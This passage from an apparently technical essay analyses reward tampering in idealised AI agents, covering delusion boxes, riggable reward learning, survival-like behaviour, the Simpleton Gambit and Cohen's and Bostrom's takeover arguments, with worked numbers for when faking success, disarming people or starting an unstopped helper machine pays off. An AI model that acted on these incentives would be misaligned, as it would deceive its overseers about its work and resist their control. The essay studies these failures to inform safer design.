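| 0.92 | 0.99 or 0.20 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 or 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Some defenders of Good's principle would not call the first row an exception. Wheeler argues that supposed exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, which an agent should weigh like any other cost. On that view, the load test has a hidden cost of 0.09 of a reward. This view is reasonable, but it doesn't help the designer, because the robot still doesn't run the test.

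Economists have studied the same structure in people. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) call avoidance "active" only when someone knows that the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. In one experiment they review, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the less serious of two herpes viruses, and 16 per cent did so for the more serious one. Golman and colleagues explain much of this behaviour by assuming that utility depends directly on beliefs as well as on actual outcomes.

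If utility is a concave function of belief, a loss of confidence does more harm than an equal gain does good, so a person avoids information at every level of belief. Golman and colleagues consider this prediction too broad, since people sometimes pay for information they can't use. They also describe people who make coarse judgments, such as "good" or "bad". When the evidence is just above the threshold for a favourable judgment, more evidence can reaffirm the judgment or disappoint the person, but is unlikely to elate them. The robot is in this position when its belief is 0.92. But in the health studies that Golman and colleagues review, people with gloomier expectations tend to avoid information more, while the robot seeks tests when its belief is low and avoids them when it is high.

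### Steering what the agent learns about its goal

So far the robot has known exactly what earns its reward. Many designs instead have an agent learn its reward function from people, which gives it another reason to control what it learns. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* distinguished an agent that deludes itself to satisfy a fixed utility function from one that shifts the evidence towards utility functions that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) later developed a general theory of the second problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, for agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time.

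In their framework, a learning process assigns a probability *P*(*R* | *h*) to each candidate reward function *R* after a complete history *h*. The agent chooses the policy π, or rule for selecting actions, with the highest value

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R(h).$$

The history appears in both *P*(*R* | *h*) and *R*(*h*). It determines both how well the agent has done and which reward function counts, so the agent can increase its value by ending up with a reward function that gives higher rewards.

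Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world based on a child who asks a parent for career advice. The agent can walk to a pile of money, worth 10 under a "banker" reward function, or to a stethoscope, worth 1 under a "doctor" reward function. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the agent asks determines which function applies, and until then each function has a weight of one half. The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method.

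In one version, both parents would answer "doctor" and the agent's prior already reflects this. If the agent asks, it can earn at most slightly less than 1. If it asks nobody and goes straight to the money, its nominal reward is 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). The trained agent takes the money without asking, although this earns it −0.1 under the doctor function. It avoids asking because having the answer in its history would change its reward function, even though the answer would tell it nothing new.

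The same flaw can also make an agent ask questions needlessly. In another version, the agent knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It walks to its mother to hear the answer and then returns for the money, earning 9.5 in total. Going directly to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker function, and the detour is also worse under the doctor function.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it ends up with on average. They prove that a process is riggable exactly when, for some relabelling of its reward functions, the agent's optimal policy is certain to do worse than another policy under every reward function it might learn.

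A one-time reward weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. The gap between 10 and 1 disappears if either goal is worth 1, but one goal may still be quicker. Suppose the robot has materials for a single bridge. A footbridge takes three steps and a road bridge eight. The robot knows that its owners would say "road bridge" if it spent a step asking them, and until it asks, each kind counts for half. If reward halves at each step, building a footbridge without asking is worth 1/2 × 2<sup>−3</sup>, or 1/16, while asking first is worth 2<sup>−9</sup>, or 1/512. The robot does not ask. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values are about 0.49 and 0.91, so it asks. (This example is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper.)

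An agent that cannot shift the average can still tamper with its reward. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning and learns from a coin flip whether it will play white or black. Before the flip, it can reverse its reward function. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent reverses its reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

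They therefore propose a stronger condition, that the process be *uninfluenceable*. This means that the environment alone determines the correct reward function, and the agent's observations only provide evidence about it. Asking is then like probing the riverbed. Good's theorem applies again if the question is free and the reward doesn't otherwise depend on having asked.

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function people will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write one itself. If the instruction instead refers to what people *would have written* had they never turned the agent on, writing its own reward function gives the agent no evidence about what theirs would have been. In the grid world, Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct reward as whatever the mother would say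 if the agent went straight to her. The agent that already knew she would say "doctor" went directly to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

The method requires a lot of work in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. The designer of an uninfluenceable process may even have to define what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

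## How far the behaviour resembles self-preservation

So far, the robot on the riverbank could lose its reward by wrecking the site, but nothing could stop its program from running. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in the second half of their paper. An agent that can stop running has something to lose while it fakes its success, and they argue that some agents then act as if their only aim were to survive. Their argument is detailed for the reinforcement-learning agent but much less so for the agent with a one-time reward.

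### Code that the environment can rewrite

In the extended model, the agent's code is part of the inner environment, like the river and the girders, so events there can change it. A device outside the environment executes the code infinitely fast, which keeps the agent a perfect planner. Each execution produces an action with three parts,

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\; a^e_t,\; c'_t \rangle,$$

where the first two parts are the box's program and the motor command, as before, and *c'<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's proposal for its own next version. The environment responds with

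$$o_t = \langle o''_t,\; c_t \rangle.$$

Here *o''<sub>t</sub>* is the image that comes out of the box, and *c<sub>t</sub>* is the code that the device will run next, which may differ from the code the agent proposed. For example, if a flood short-circuits the robot's computer, *c<sub>t</sub>* is an empty program, and if a technician edits one line, *c<sub>t</sub>* differs slightly from the proposal.

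The earlier value equations assumed that the same agent would make every future choice. The new one allows for a successor:

$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h', c(h'))\,\bigr], \qquad h' = hao.$$

*c*(*h'*) is the action that the returned code would choose after the history *h'*, but the utility function *u* is always the one in the original code, even in futures where other code chooses the actions. The robot's destruction therefore affects utility only through what would happen to the images afterwards. A picture of a bridge that would arrive anyway counts as much as one the robot produced itself.

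Ring and Orseau compare their agents with a *survival agent*, whose utility depends only on whether its initial code *c*<sub>0</sub> is intact:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Like the reinforcement-learning agent, it looks *m* steps ahead, so it maximises the expected number of those steps on which its code is unchanged. A technician who improved the code would reduce the agent's utility as much as one who erased it. If the code were deleted and then restored exactly, the agent would lose utility only for the steps in between.

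The survival agent gains little from the delusion box, because the agent's utility depends on the code that actually runs next, and a fake image would only hide threats to that code. Ring and Orseau consider it "intuitively clear" that the agent avoids the box's interference, except in environments that would modify the agent for not using the box.

A survival agent has some reason to explore, because it can avoid dangers only if it knows about them. According to Statement 5, it will still stop exploring in some environments. The argument uses an environment with two commands. Command 1 leaves the agent's code alone, while command 0 deletes the code for one step and then restores it, so the agent loses one unit of utility each time it issues command 0. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never issues command 0 again.

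Its belief may be out of date by then. Suppose command 0 has since become harmless and now opens a shutter through which the agent could see a flood coming. The agent will not find out, because it would have to issue the command to do so. Ring and Orseau borrow the technique from an earlier proof about AIXI. Unlike the robot that declined a free load test to protect its confidence, the survival agent avoids exploring because it expects to lose a step of existence. It may therefore miss information that would have kept it intact for longer.

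### When a reward-collecting agent acts like a survival agent

Statement 6 is the closest Ring and Orseau come to proving that tampering leads to self-preservation. Given a delusion box and some special conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. "Optimal" here means both agents already know the true environment.

The conditions require the agent's code to be either the original or a "simpleton", which always issues the same command, proposes itself as the next version, and makes the box output 0. They also require the observation to have enough room for both the altered reward and information about the true reward.

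Since the two agents have the same horizon, Ring and Orseau only have to show that their utilities match. As long as the original code is running, the best it can do is program the box to deliver a reward of 1. If the simpleton has taken its place, the box outputs 0 and the reward is 0. Hence

$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0.$$

An agent that adds up its rewards is then counting the steps on which its code was intact. If a flood will replace it with the simpleton after 60 steps, it and the survival agent both expect about 60 units of utility, and both will give up the same amount to postpone the flood. The equivalence is not quite exact, because the survival agent's utility was defined with *c<sub>t</sub>* instead of *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, so for the same *m* it looks one step further ahead. Lengthening the other agent's horizon by one step removes the difference.

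The simpleton's use of the box matters much more. The reinforcement-learning agent preserves itself in Statement 6 because its faked reward stops if its original code does not survive. In a variation not in the paper, the agent's last program would stay in the box after the agent had gone, as a rewired sensor might. The reward would then be 1 at every step whether or not the original code survived, and the agent would have no reason to protect it.

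Ring and Orseau interpret the result more broadly, writing that real-world reinforcement-learning agents with access to such a box can behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". Their claim is plausible where the agent has to keep renewing its faked input, but for learning agents it relies on convergence that they expect but do not prove.

### The goal-seeking agent's options

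The paper is inconsistent about the goal-seeking agent. Its introduction groups this agent with those that "come to resemble the survival agents", and its conclusion makes a similar claim, but no numbered statement supports this. When Ring and Orseau discuss the case itself, they call it "less clear" because it seems to depend heavily on the goal.

The argument for Statement 6 does not work here. It requires a utility of 1 at every step on which the code is intact, but the goal-seeking agent's total utility can never exceed 1. If reward comes only on first success, a robot that passes its test at step 4 and loses its code at step 5 gets the same total utility as one that passes at step 4 and survives to step 100. A survival agent would value the first future at 4 and the second at 100.

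A robot judged at the end is more like a survival agent, because it may have to stay intact until the final date to produce its fake image. The two can still prefer different plans. Suppose one plan keeps the code intact for 99 steps and then certainly destroys it, while another destroys it immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise preserves it for all 100. The survival agent prefers the first plan, because it expects the code to last 99 steps rather than 50. A robot that must show a fake image at step 100 prefers the second, because it has no chance of doing so under the first.

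According to Ring and Orseau, the goal-seeking agent will likely either look for a safe state and then use the delusion box for as long as the test requires, or pursue the real goal without the box. It may choose the box if pursuing the real goal is dangerous. They suggest it could reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment.

The robot needs a safe state because replacing its camera images with fake ones blinds it to danger. The reinforcement-learning agent in Statement 6 can watch for a flood while it collects its false reward, but the robot has to arrange protection beforehand that works unattended. For example, it might move to higher ground or lock itself in a shed.

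Whether this is worth the delay depends on the discount. Suppose faking takes four steps, and in each of them the robot has a 30 per cent risk of destruction. It could first spend two steps finding shelter, at a risk of 5 per cent per step, which would reduce the risk while faking to 1 per cent per step. With γ again the weight of a reward that arrives one step later, the two plans are worth

$$v_{\text{fake now}} = 0.70^4\,\gamma^4, \qquad v_{\text{shelter first}} = 0.95^2 \cdot 0.99^4\,\gamma^6.$$

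Sheltering first raises the robot's chance of surviving long enough to collect the reward from 24 to 87 per cent. But if the reward's value halves with each step of delay, faking immediately is worth 0.0150 and sheltering first only 0.0135, so the robot takes the risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, faking immediately is worth 0.158 and sheltering first 0.461, so it shelters first. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.53, so the robot fakes immediately only if it is almost as impatient as Ring and Orseau's.

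The robot could also build the real bridge. Suppose this takes six steps and succeeds if the robot survives. Building then takes as long as sheltering and faking, so the discount doesn't affect the choice between them. The robot prefers building if the risk is below about 2.4 per cent per step and the sheltered fake if it is higher. The table shows one case of each.

| Plan | Steps | Chance of surviving until the reward | Value at 1/2 per step | Value at 0.9 per step |
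|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake at once | 4 | 0.240 | 0.0150 | 0.158 |
| Shelter, then fake | 6 | 0.867 | 0.0135 | 0.461 |
| Build, at 2% risk per step | 6 | 0.886 | 0.0138 | 0.471 |
| Build, at 3% risk per step | 6 | 0.833 | 0.0130 | 0.443 |

A survival agent on the same riverbank would shelter. If the risk stayed at 30 per cent per step without shelter and 1 per cent with it, the agent could expect to be intact for about 2 of the next 100 steps without shelter and about 58 with it. The impatient robot gives up most of those intact steps to get its reward two steps earlier. Survival is only a means to reward for this robot, and because only its first success is rewarded, it needs to survive only until then.

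### Giving up intelligence for the reward

An agent may even agree to its own ruin if the reward is high enough. The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), examines this with the Simpleton Gambit. A trusted scientist offers an operation that will bring eternal happiness but leave the patient as intelligent as a stone, with a small chance of failure. For an artificial agent, the operation is to replace its own code with a program that always takes the same action. The environment in this paper can read the agent's code but cannot change it, so it can reward the agent for the replacement but cannot force it.

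The reinforcement-learning agent accepts if it is confident enough that the offer is genuine, specifically if *P* > 1/(2 − *r*), where *P* is the probability that it is genuine and *r* is the average reward for declining. The condition for using the delusion box has the same form. So although this agent behaves exactly like a survival agent in Statement 6, it will destroy its own intelligence if the reward continues afterwards. The survival agent can't receive a comparable offer, because any deal that replaces its code reduces its utility to 0.

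Orseau and Ring make a narrower claim about goal-seeking agents, arguing that these agents accept the gambit "for some goals". They consider an environment in which the agent can reach its goal only by modifying itself, and acknowledge that such an environment may not exist for every goal. An agent that knew it was in this environment would accept immediately, while a learning agent would first see its other methods fail. Those failures rule out the programs in which the other methods work, so the programs that require self-modification gain weight. The agent accepts once they make up more than half of the total weight.

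That threshold is higher than it needs to be. If every other method is hopeless, declining is worth nothing, and any chance that the offer is genuine is enough. If the robot could still build, the comparison resembles the one for the delusion box. Suppose somebody promises to show it a picture of a finished bridge at the next observation if it erases its planning code, and building would take five steps. With halving, the robot accepts if *P* exceeds 2<sup>−4</sup>, or 1/16. With a discount factor of 0.99, *P* must exceed about 0.96. After a failed fake, the robot could start building, but a failed gambit leaves no robot capable of building anything. (These figures are not in the companion paper.)

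*Simpleton Gambit*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, states more generally that a utility-maximising agent would accept the deal. This follows from the entry's definition of the deal as one that brings a larger reward than anything else the agent could do. The definition does not establish that such a deal exists for every utility function.

Giving up intelligence is also different from giving up a goal. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* considers agents whose utility function may change. An agent that judges each step by the function it has at that step will accept the gambit if the promised utility outweighs what it would lose according to its present function. An agent that judges everything by its final function will certainly accept, since it can choose a final function that is easy to satisfy.

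The goal-seeking robot would not make that trade. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences and evaluates the future with its current utility function. The value equation above meets both conditions. The robot therefore gains nothing by replacing its test with one that accepts any image, because its current test would still reject the wrong ones. But it may well erase its planning code if this gets it an image that passes. "Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's current goal, so a designer who wanted a bridge would still get only a picture.

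### What death is worth

Whether the robot has reason to avoid destruction also depends on what happens afterwards. In Ring and Orseau's model, when an agent loses its code, the history continues with other code in control. A robot that is judged at the final date and has taped a photograph over its lens can lose its code and still "succeed", provided nobody removes the photograph.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead treat death as a state that the agent cannot leave and in which its reward is always 0. Some of AIXI's candidate programs may stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin et al. interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

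Because death has a fixed value of 0, whether the agent prefers to survive depends on the range of its rewards. Death is never better than continuing if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and never worse if they lie between −1 and 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one, though it would not affect the behaviour of an agent that could not die.

Until a robot with a one-time reward first succeeds, staying alive is worth the robot's expected discounted reward, which is 0.461 in the example with shelter. Once it has received the reward, every possible future, including death, is worth 0, so it has no reason to avoid destruction or to seek it. The robot becomes indifferent earlier if it becomes certain that it can never pass the test.

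The resemblance to self-preservation depends on the robot's utility being 0 while it works. A designer who wanted a bridge quickly might instead subtract 1 at every step until a passing image arrived, and subtract nothing after that. A robot that could not die would then try to finish as soon as possible. But if the robot can die and death is worth 0, driving into the river might be the fastest way to stop the losses.

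### Criticism of general power-seeking arguments

Many people have argued that AI systems with very different goals would resist being shut down and seek power, since both help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading versions of this argument do not establish a danger of catastrophe, because they do not show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

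A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 concerns the different ways of reassigning an agent's rewards among the possible states of its environment. Roughly, at least as many of these assignments favour moving to a state with more options as favour the opposite. Being shut down leaves an agent with no options, so most assignments favour avoiding it.

Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reassigned versions of them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem's reasoning implies that most agents would then choose to go there. So either shutdown avoidance is easy to fix, or counting options is a poor guide to behaviour.

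The argument about the robot derives its behaviour from a single utility function. It does not count options or reassign rewards, so neither objection affects it. In the example with shelter, a patient robot protects itself because 0.461 is more than 0.158. In the Simpleton Gambit, a goal-seeking agent even gives up all its options for a single reward.

Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what the agent would actually do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The robot has no competing values, so it would do whatever helped it reach its goal. The criticism therefore depends on whether anyone would build an agent with such a narrow goal. Thorstad thinks language models make this less likely, and he reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds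 when he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. However, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a system would act if tampering raised its reward.

His demand for a separate argument about disempowerment does apply to Ring and Orseau. They mention eliminating threats as one way to reach a safe state, but nothing in the model shows that the robot would prefer this to hiding. Suppose the robot in the example could spend ten steps disarming everyone on the riverbank and then fake its image, all without risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 0.9<sup>14</sup>, or about 0.23, half the value of the plan that spends two steps on shelter.

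The answer changes if the robot is patient and has to keep faking the image for a long time. If the test requires a passing image every day for a year, a 1 per cent risk of failure each day leaves the robot only a 2.6 per cent chance of reaching the end. A robot that does not discount future reward would then spend many more steps eliminating the remaining risk, even though its reward can never exceed 1.

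## Whether the incentive ends when the reward has been received

A robot that must fake its image for a year has a reason to protect itself only until the year is over, because after that no action can change its reward. The designer's choice of what "once" means determines whether the reward ever becomes fixed and whether the robot can know that it has.

### Paid on first success

If the robot earns its reward with the first image that passes the test, the incentive ends there, and the robot gains nothing by renewing the fake, guarding the camera or keeping people away. It also can't be uncertain whether it has succeeded, because the test uses only the history, which Ring and Orseau's agent records exactly.

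However, an agent with nothing to gain does not necessarily stop. If the robot breaks ties by choosing the first action on a fixed list, and that action is swinging a girder, it will swing a girder at every step from then on. The designer can easily prevent this by putting "do nothing" first on the list, or by subtracting a tiny amount of utility for every motor command. This penalty would hardly affect the robot's plans before success, but afterwards it would be the only difference in utility between plans.

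The robot's indifference doesn't undo the tampering either. A photograph taped over the lens stays there unless some arbitrary action removes it, but the robot has no reason to stop its owners from taking it down.

A real machine's incentive may not end completely, because the machine has to read its history from a memory that can fail. If the robot assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to its record of the passing image being false, another passing image is worth up to a billionth of a reward. The photograph is still in place, so the robot gets that image without any effort. But a machine that acted on such small probabilities might also start to protect its memory.

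### Judged at the end

A robot judged at the end can still lose its reward after its first passing image. Suppose it has taped up its photograph by step 40, the final date is step 100, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that the wind tears the photograph off. If the robot leaves the photograph alone, the probability that it is still there at step 100 is 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 0.55. If the robot stays beside the camera and replaces the photograph whenever it comes off, the probability is 0.99, because the robot fails only if the wind tears the photograph off at the last step.

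Guarding the photograph is therefore worth 0.44 of a reward at step 40, 0.09 at step 90, and nothing after step 100. At step 40 the robot would gain by stopping the owners from removing the photograph, but after step 100 they could remove it without opposition.

Impatience does not shorten the guarding, since the discount makes no difference to the choices of a robot judged at the end.

### When the reward keeps coming

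Cohen and colleagues conclude, more alarmingly, that an agent that gains control of its reward would spend ever more energy securing it. In their example, a "magic box" displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately represents how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and a learning agent receives that number as its reward.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions. Four of them lead to an experiment:

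- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It has no overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box, as opposed to the number the camera sees. (Cohen thinks an agent that only played chess might well have such a bias, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a description of the computer running the game.)
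- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.

Both hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards. So the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, and finds that its reward matches the number on the paper.

The other two assumptions are that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could probably take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent at any winnable game. People who noticed the paper would take it away or switch the agent off, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. Cohen says that the agent would raise the probability of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup> if it could, for example by building a defence against comets. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for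 energy that people would lose, leaving them none for growing food.

Some researchers dispute that a trained system would pursue reward at all, since training may only select behaviour that happened to earn reward. Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another can succeed only if it treats the score as evidence of what it should do. This dispute matters for trained systems but not for Ring and Orseau's agents, which maximise their utility by definition.

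The first four assumptions bring a learning agent to the point where the robot starts, since the robot's test already refers to images and not to the bridge. Endless spending also requires that more reward is still to come. Suppose an agent expects one unit of reward a day for a million years, and a single failure would forfeit all of it. Reducing the probability of failure from 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> then raises its expected reward by about 330 units. The same reduction adds only 0.0000009 units for a robot judged at the end, and nothing for a robot that has already succeeded under the first-success rule.

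The gap between 330 and 0.0000009 matters only if the agent has a reason to limit its effort. If it has none, the robot judged at the end will take the same precautions until the final date as the agent with a million years ahead of it. Cohen's last step therefore holds for this robot, but only until that date.

If a robot is rewarded only for its first success, its only remaining incentives are to tamper with the reward and to secure whatever protection it needs beforehand. It would hold up the paper only to try to earn that reward, whereas an agent that can be rewarded repeatedly runs this experiment to learn something it can use later.

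### A fixed number of paperclips

Now suppose the robot earns its reward at the first step when a bridge really stands. It has built one and is 99 per cent confident that it stands. The remaining 1 per cent belongs to candidate programs in which the bridge failed and the images are misleading. More images can reduce this share, but not to zero as long as some such program fits the history.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this kind of doubt to argue that giving an AI a modest goal may not limit what it does. An AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible might use up the world in the process, and asking for only one million might not prevent this. Bostrom argues that a reasonable AI would never assign a probability of exactly zero to having failed, so continuing to act, for instance by counting and recounting the paperclips, would have a higher expected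 utility than halting. The AI could then turn a large part of the available resources into equipment for a goal that looks harmless, which Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. He allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation or a penalty for strategies with very wide-ranging effects.

The robot's case shows how much there is to gain. Let *p* be its confidence that the bridge has stood, *s* the probability that it could put things right if the bridge has not, and *k* the number of steps this would take. Then

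$$v_{\text{continue}} = (1-p)\,s\,\gamma^{k}, \qquad v_{\text{halt}} = 0.$$

When the robot is 99 per cent confident that it has received the reward, it can expect to gain at most 0.01 of a reward by continuing. An action that removed the whole risk of failure would be worth taking if the robot lost less than 0.01 by it, and one that removed half the risk if the robot lost less than 0.005. If the robot loses nothing by acting, it continues however small the remaining risk is.

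The factor *s* qualifies Bostrom's example, because counting does not by itself make success more likely. The AI gains from a recount only because it could make more paperclips if some were missing. Likewise, a robot that has used up its girders and can't repair anything has no reason to inspect the bridge, even if it still has doubts about it.

A looser target reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a commentary on the book that considers a target of 800,000 to 1.5 million paperclips. An AI that aimed for the middle of that range could miscount by hundreds of thousands and still succeed. However, Bostrom's argument requires only that the probability of failure be above zero, and it still would be.

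### Discounts, costs and stopping rules

Discounting makes further work less valuable. Suppose the robot needs one step to inspect the bridge and five to rebuild it, and a rebuilt bridge would stand with probability 0.9. Without a discount, continuing is worth 0.009. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, it is worth 0.0085, and with a factor of 0.5, it is worth 0.00014. Halting is worth zero, so the robot inspects the bridge in every case.

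*Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable than direct work on the problem. This holds while there is direct work to do. Once the bridge appears to be finished, the only alternatives to a slow investment are quicker checks and doing nothing. Discounting makes the robot try the quick checks first, but it does not make doing nothing the best choice.

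A penalty on effort is more effective. If each step of work carries a penalty of 0.01, building the bridge carries a total penalty of 0.05, which is easily worth it for a reward of 1. The inspection carries a penalty of 0.01 and can gain the robot at most 0.009, so the robot builds the bridge and then stops.

If every round of checking carries the same penalty, the robot eventually stops, however small the penalty is. Suppose each round of inspection and repair removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, so that the rounds are worth 0.009, 0.0009 and so on. With a penalty of one millionth per round, the robot stops after four rounds. With a penalty a million times smaller, one trillionth, it stops after ten.

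The weakness of penalizing effort is that effort is hard to measure. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that people have an intuitive sense that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. If the penalty applies only to the robot's own motor commands, the robot can use a few of them to start another machine that does the checking. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes limiting all the energy used by anything under the AI's control, but does not explain how to determine what is under its control. The penalty also has to reflect harm to other people, because a giant computer could add little to the robot's measured effort and still be disastrous for everyone living nearby.

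The other obvious remedy is a fixed stopping rule, such as stopping once success is 95 per cent probable. According to the IEET commentary, Bostrom objects that there is no guarantee the AI would reach 95 per cent in a way people would find natural. This is a weaker claim than the one about recounting, because nothing now pushes the AI towards an extreme plan, although the rule doesn't exclude one. The commentary reaches no conclusion about Bostrom's scenarios, since it is hard to say how far-fetched a possibility can be before it stops counting as a serious risk.

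The rule is riskier if the designer adds it to an agent that still maximises expected utility. Suppose the robot's code shuts it down as soon as its confidence reaches 0.95. The robot is at 0.94 and can either tighten some bolts, which would bring it to 0.95, or start a second machine that has no stopping rule and will keep reinforcing the bridge until it is 99.9 per cent likely to stand. Either action triggers the shutdown, because the robot can predict what the second machine will do. But starting the second machine is worth 0.049 more, so the robot starts it if the extra disutility of doing so is smaller than that.

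Rewarding the robot for reaching 0.95 would remove this motive. But it would make confidence the goal, which can give the robot a reason to avoid informative tests.

### Faking or doubt

A robot with a goal about images can be certain that it has succeeded, because only the images matter. For the same reason, it can succeed by supplying the images itself. If its goal is about the bridge, supplying images doesn't achieve it, but the robot then has to infer its success from evidence that could be misleading.

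This also limits what a designer can do with instructions. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposes telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world, and argues that an AI that could understand "ten paperclips" could understand the rest too. That may be so, but the AI also has to know when to start doing nothing. If it must wait until ten paperclips really exist, it can never be certain that they do. If it only has to wait until the camera shows ten paperclips, a picture of them would meet the condition.

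Timing matters too, because a goal about the world can also have a final date. The table compares the possible combinations, assuming that effort carries no penalty and the robot can still repair or replace the bridge.

| When the robot earns its reward | Does a fake image earn it? | What the robot can still gain after apparent success | When the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first passing image | Yes | Nothing | At that image |
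| If the image passes at the final date | Yes | A safer image, by guarding the camera or the fake | At the final date |
| At the first step when a bridge stands | No | A second chance, by checking and rebuilding | Never, while any doubt remains |
| If a bridge stands at the final date | No | A safer bridge, by checking, guarding and reinforcing it | At the final date |

A robot in the last row may never find out whether it succeeded. At step 101 it may still be only 99 per cent confident that a bridge stood at step 100, but it can no longer change whether one did, so it has no further incentive to act. Permanent doubt leads to endless activity only if a later success would still count, as it would in Bostrom's example if the million paperclips have no deadline.

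A final date therefore gives the designer a goal that resists faking and also ends. It does not limit what the robot does before that date, and a patient robot that loses no reward by making an effort would use every remaining step to reduce the risk.

The robot also must not be able to influence or doubt the date. In the formal model the date is a number of steps, but a real machine needs a clock. Cohen warns in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent that cares only about the next hour of reward might break the clock so that the hour never ends. A robot with a one-time reward could instead gain by moving the clock forward, if the bridge is standing now and will be judged when the clock reaches a certain time. A robot that thought its clock might be slightly fast would keep guarding the bridge after the apparent deadline.

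An agent's doubt about whether it has succeeded is less dangerous if its goal also depends on how it removes that doubt. Cohen accepts that an agent with a goal about the world might seek power to make sure it succeeds, even if it has no interest in faking anything. But he points out that if the goal is for a particular person to be satisfied, a takeover might well leave that person dissatisfied. A goal that concerns only a bridge would not discourage a takeover in this way.

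A goal the agent can't fake, such as finding a proof, also avoids the doubt about whether it has succeeded, at least in the formal model, because a valid proof in the history leaves nothing to check. The agent is then safe once it has found a proof, but the search can still be dangerous. Bostrom imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers.

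## Designs that change what the utility function measures

The robot can fake success because its test applies to images, and an image of a bridge is much easier to make than a bridge. The designs below change what the robot's utility depends on, so that a fake image gives it no utility. A designer could instead try to take away the robot's means of faking, but a capable enough machine may find others.

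### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard proposed building artificial agents that evaluate their goals using an internal model of their environment rather than what they currently observe. He gave the example of his dogs, which were out of his sight. He was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he judged from his mental picture of the house that they were reasonably happy.

Such an agent first needs a model. During a training period, it acts so as to learn about its environment, and it then picks the single program that best explains its history:

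$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q \; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Unlike Ring and Orseau's candidate programs, these programs can make random choices. They also have internal states that the agent never observes directly. In the robot's model, one such state might be a variable that is true whenever there is a bridge across the river.

The agent then has to locate the goal variable. The designer can't point to it in advance, because the model does not exist yet, so the designer supplies a description and an algorithm that matches the description to some part of the learned model. Finally, the agent averages utility over all the sequences *z* of internal states that its history leaves open. Writing *q*<sub>0</sub> for the chosen program λ(*h*),

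$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

If a standing bridge is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, this sum is the probability that the bridge stands, given everything the robot has done and seen.

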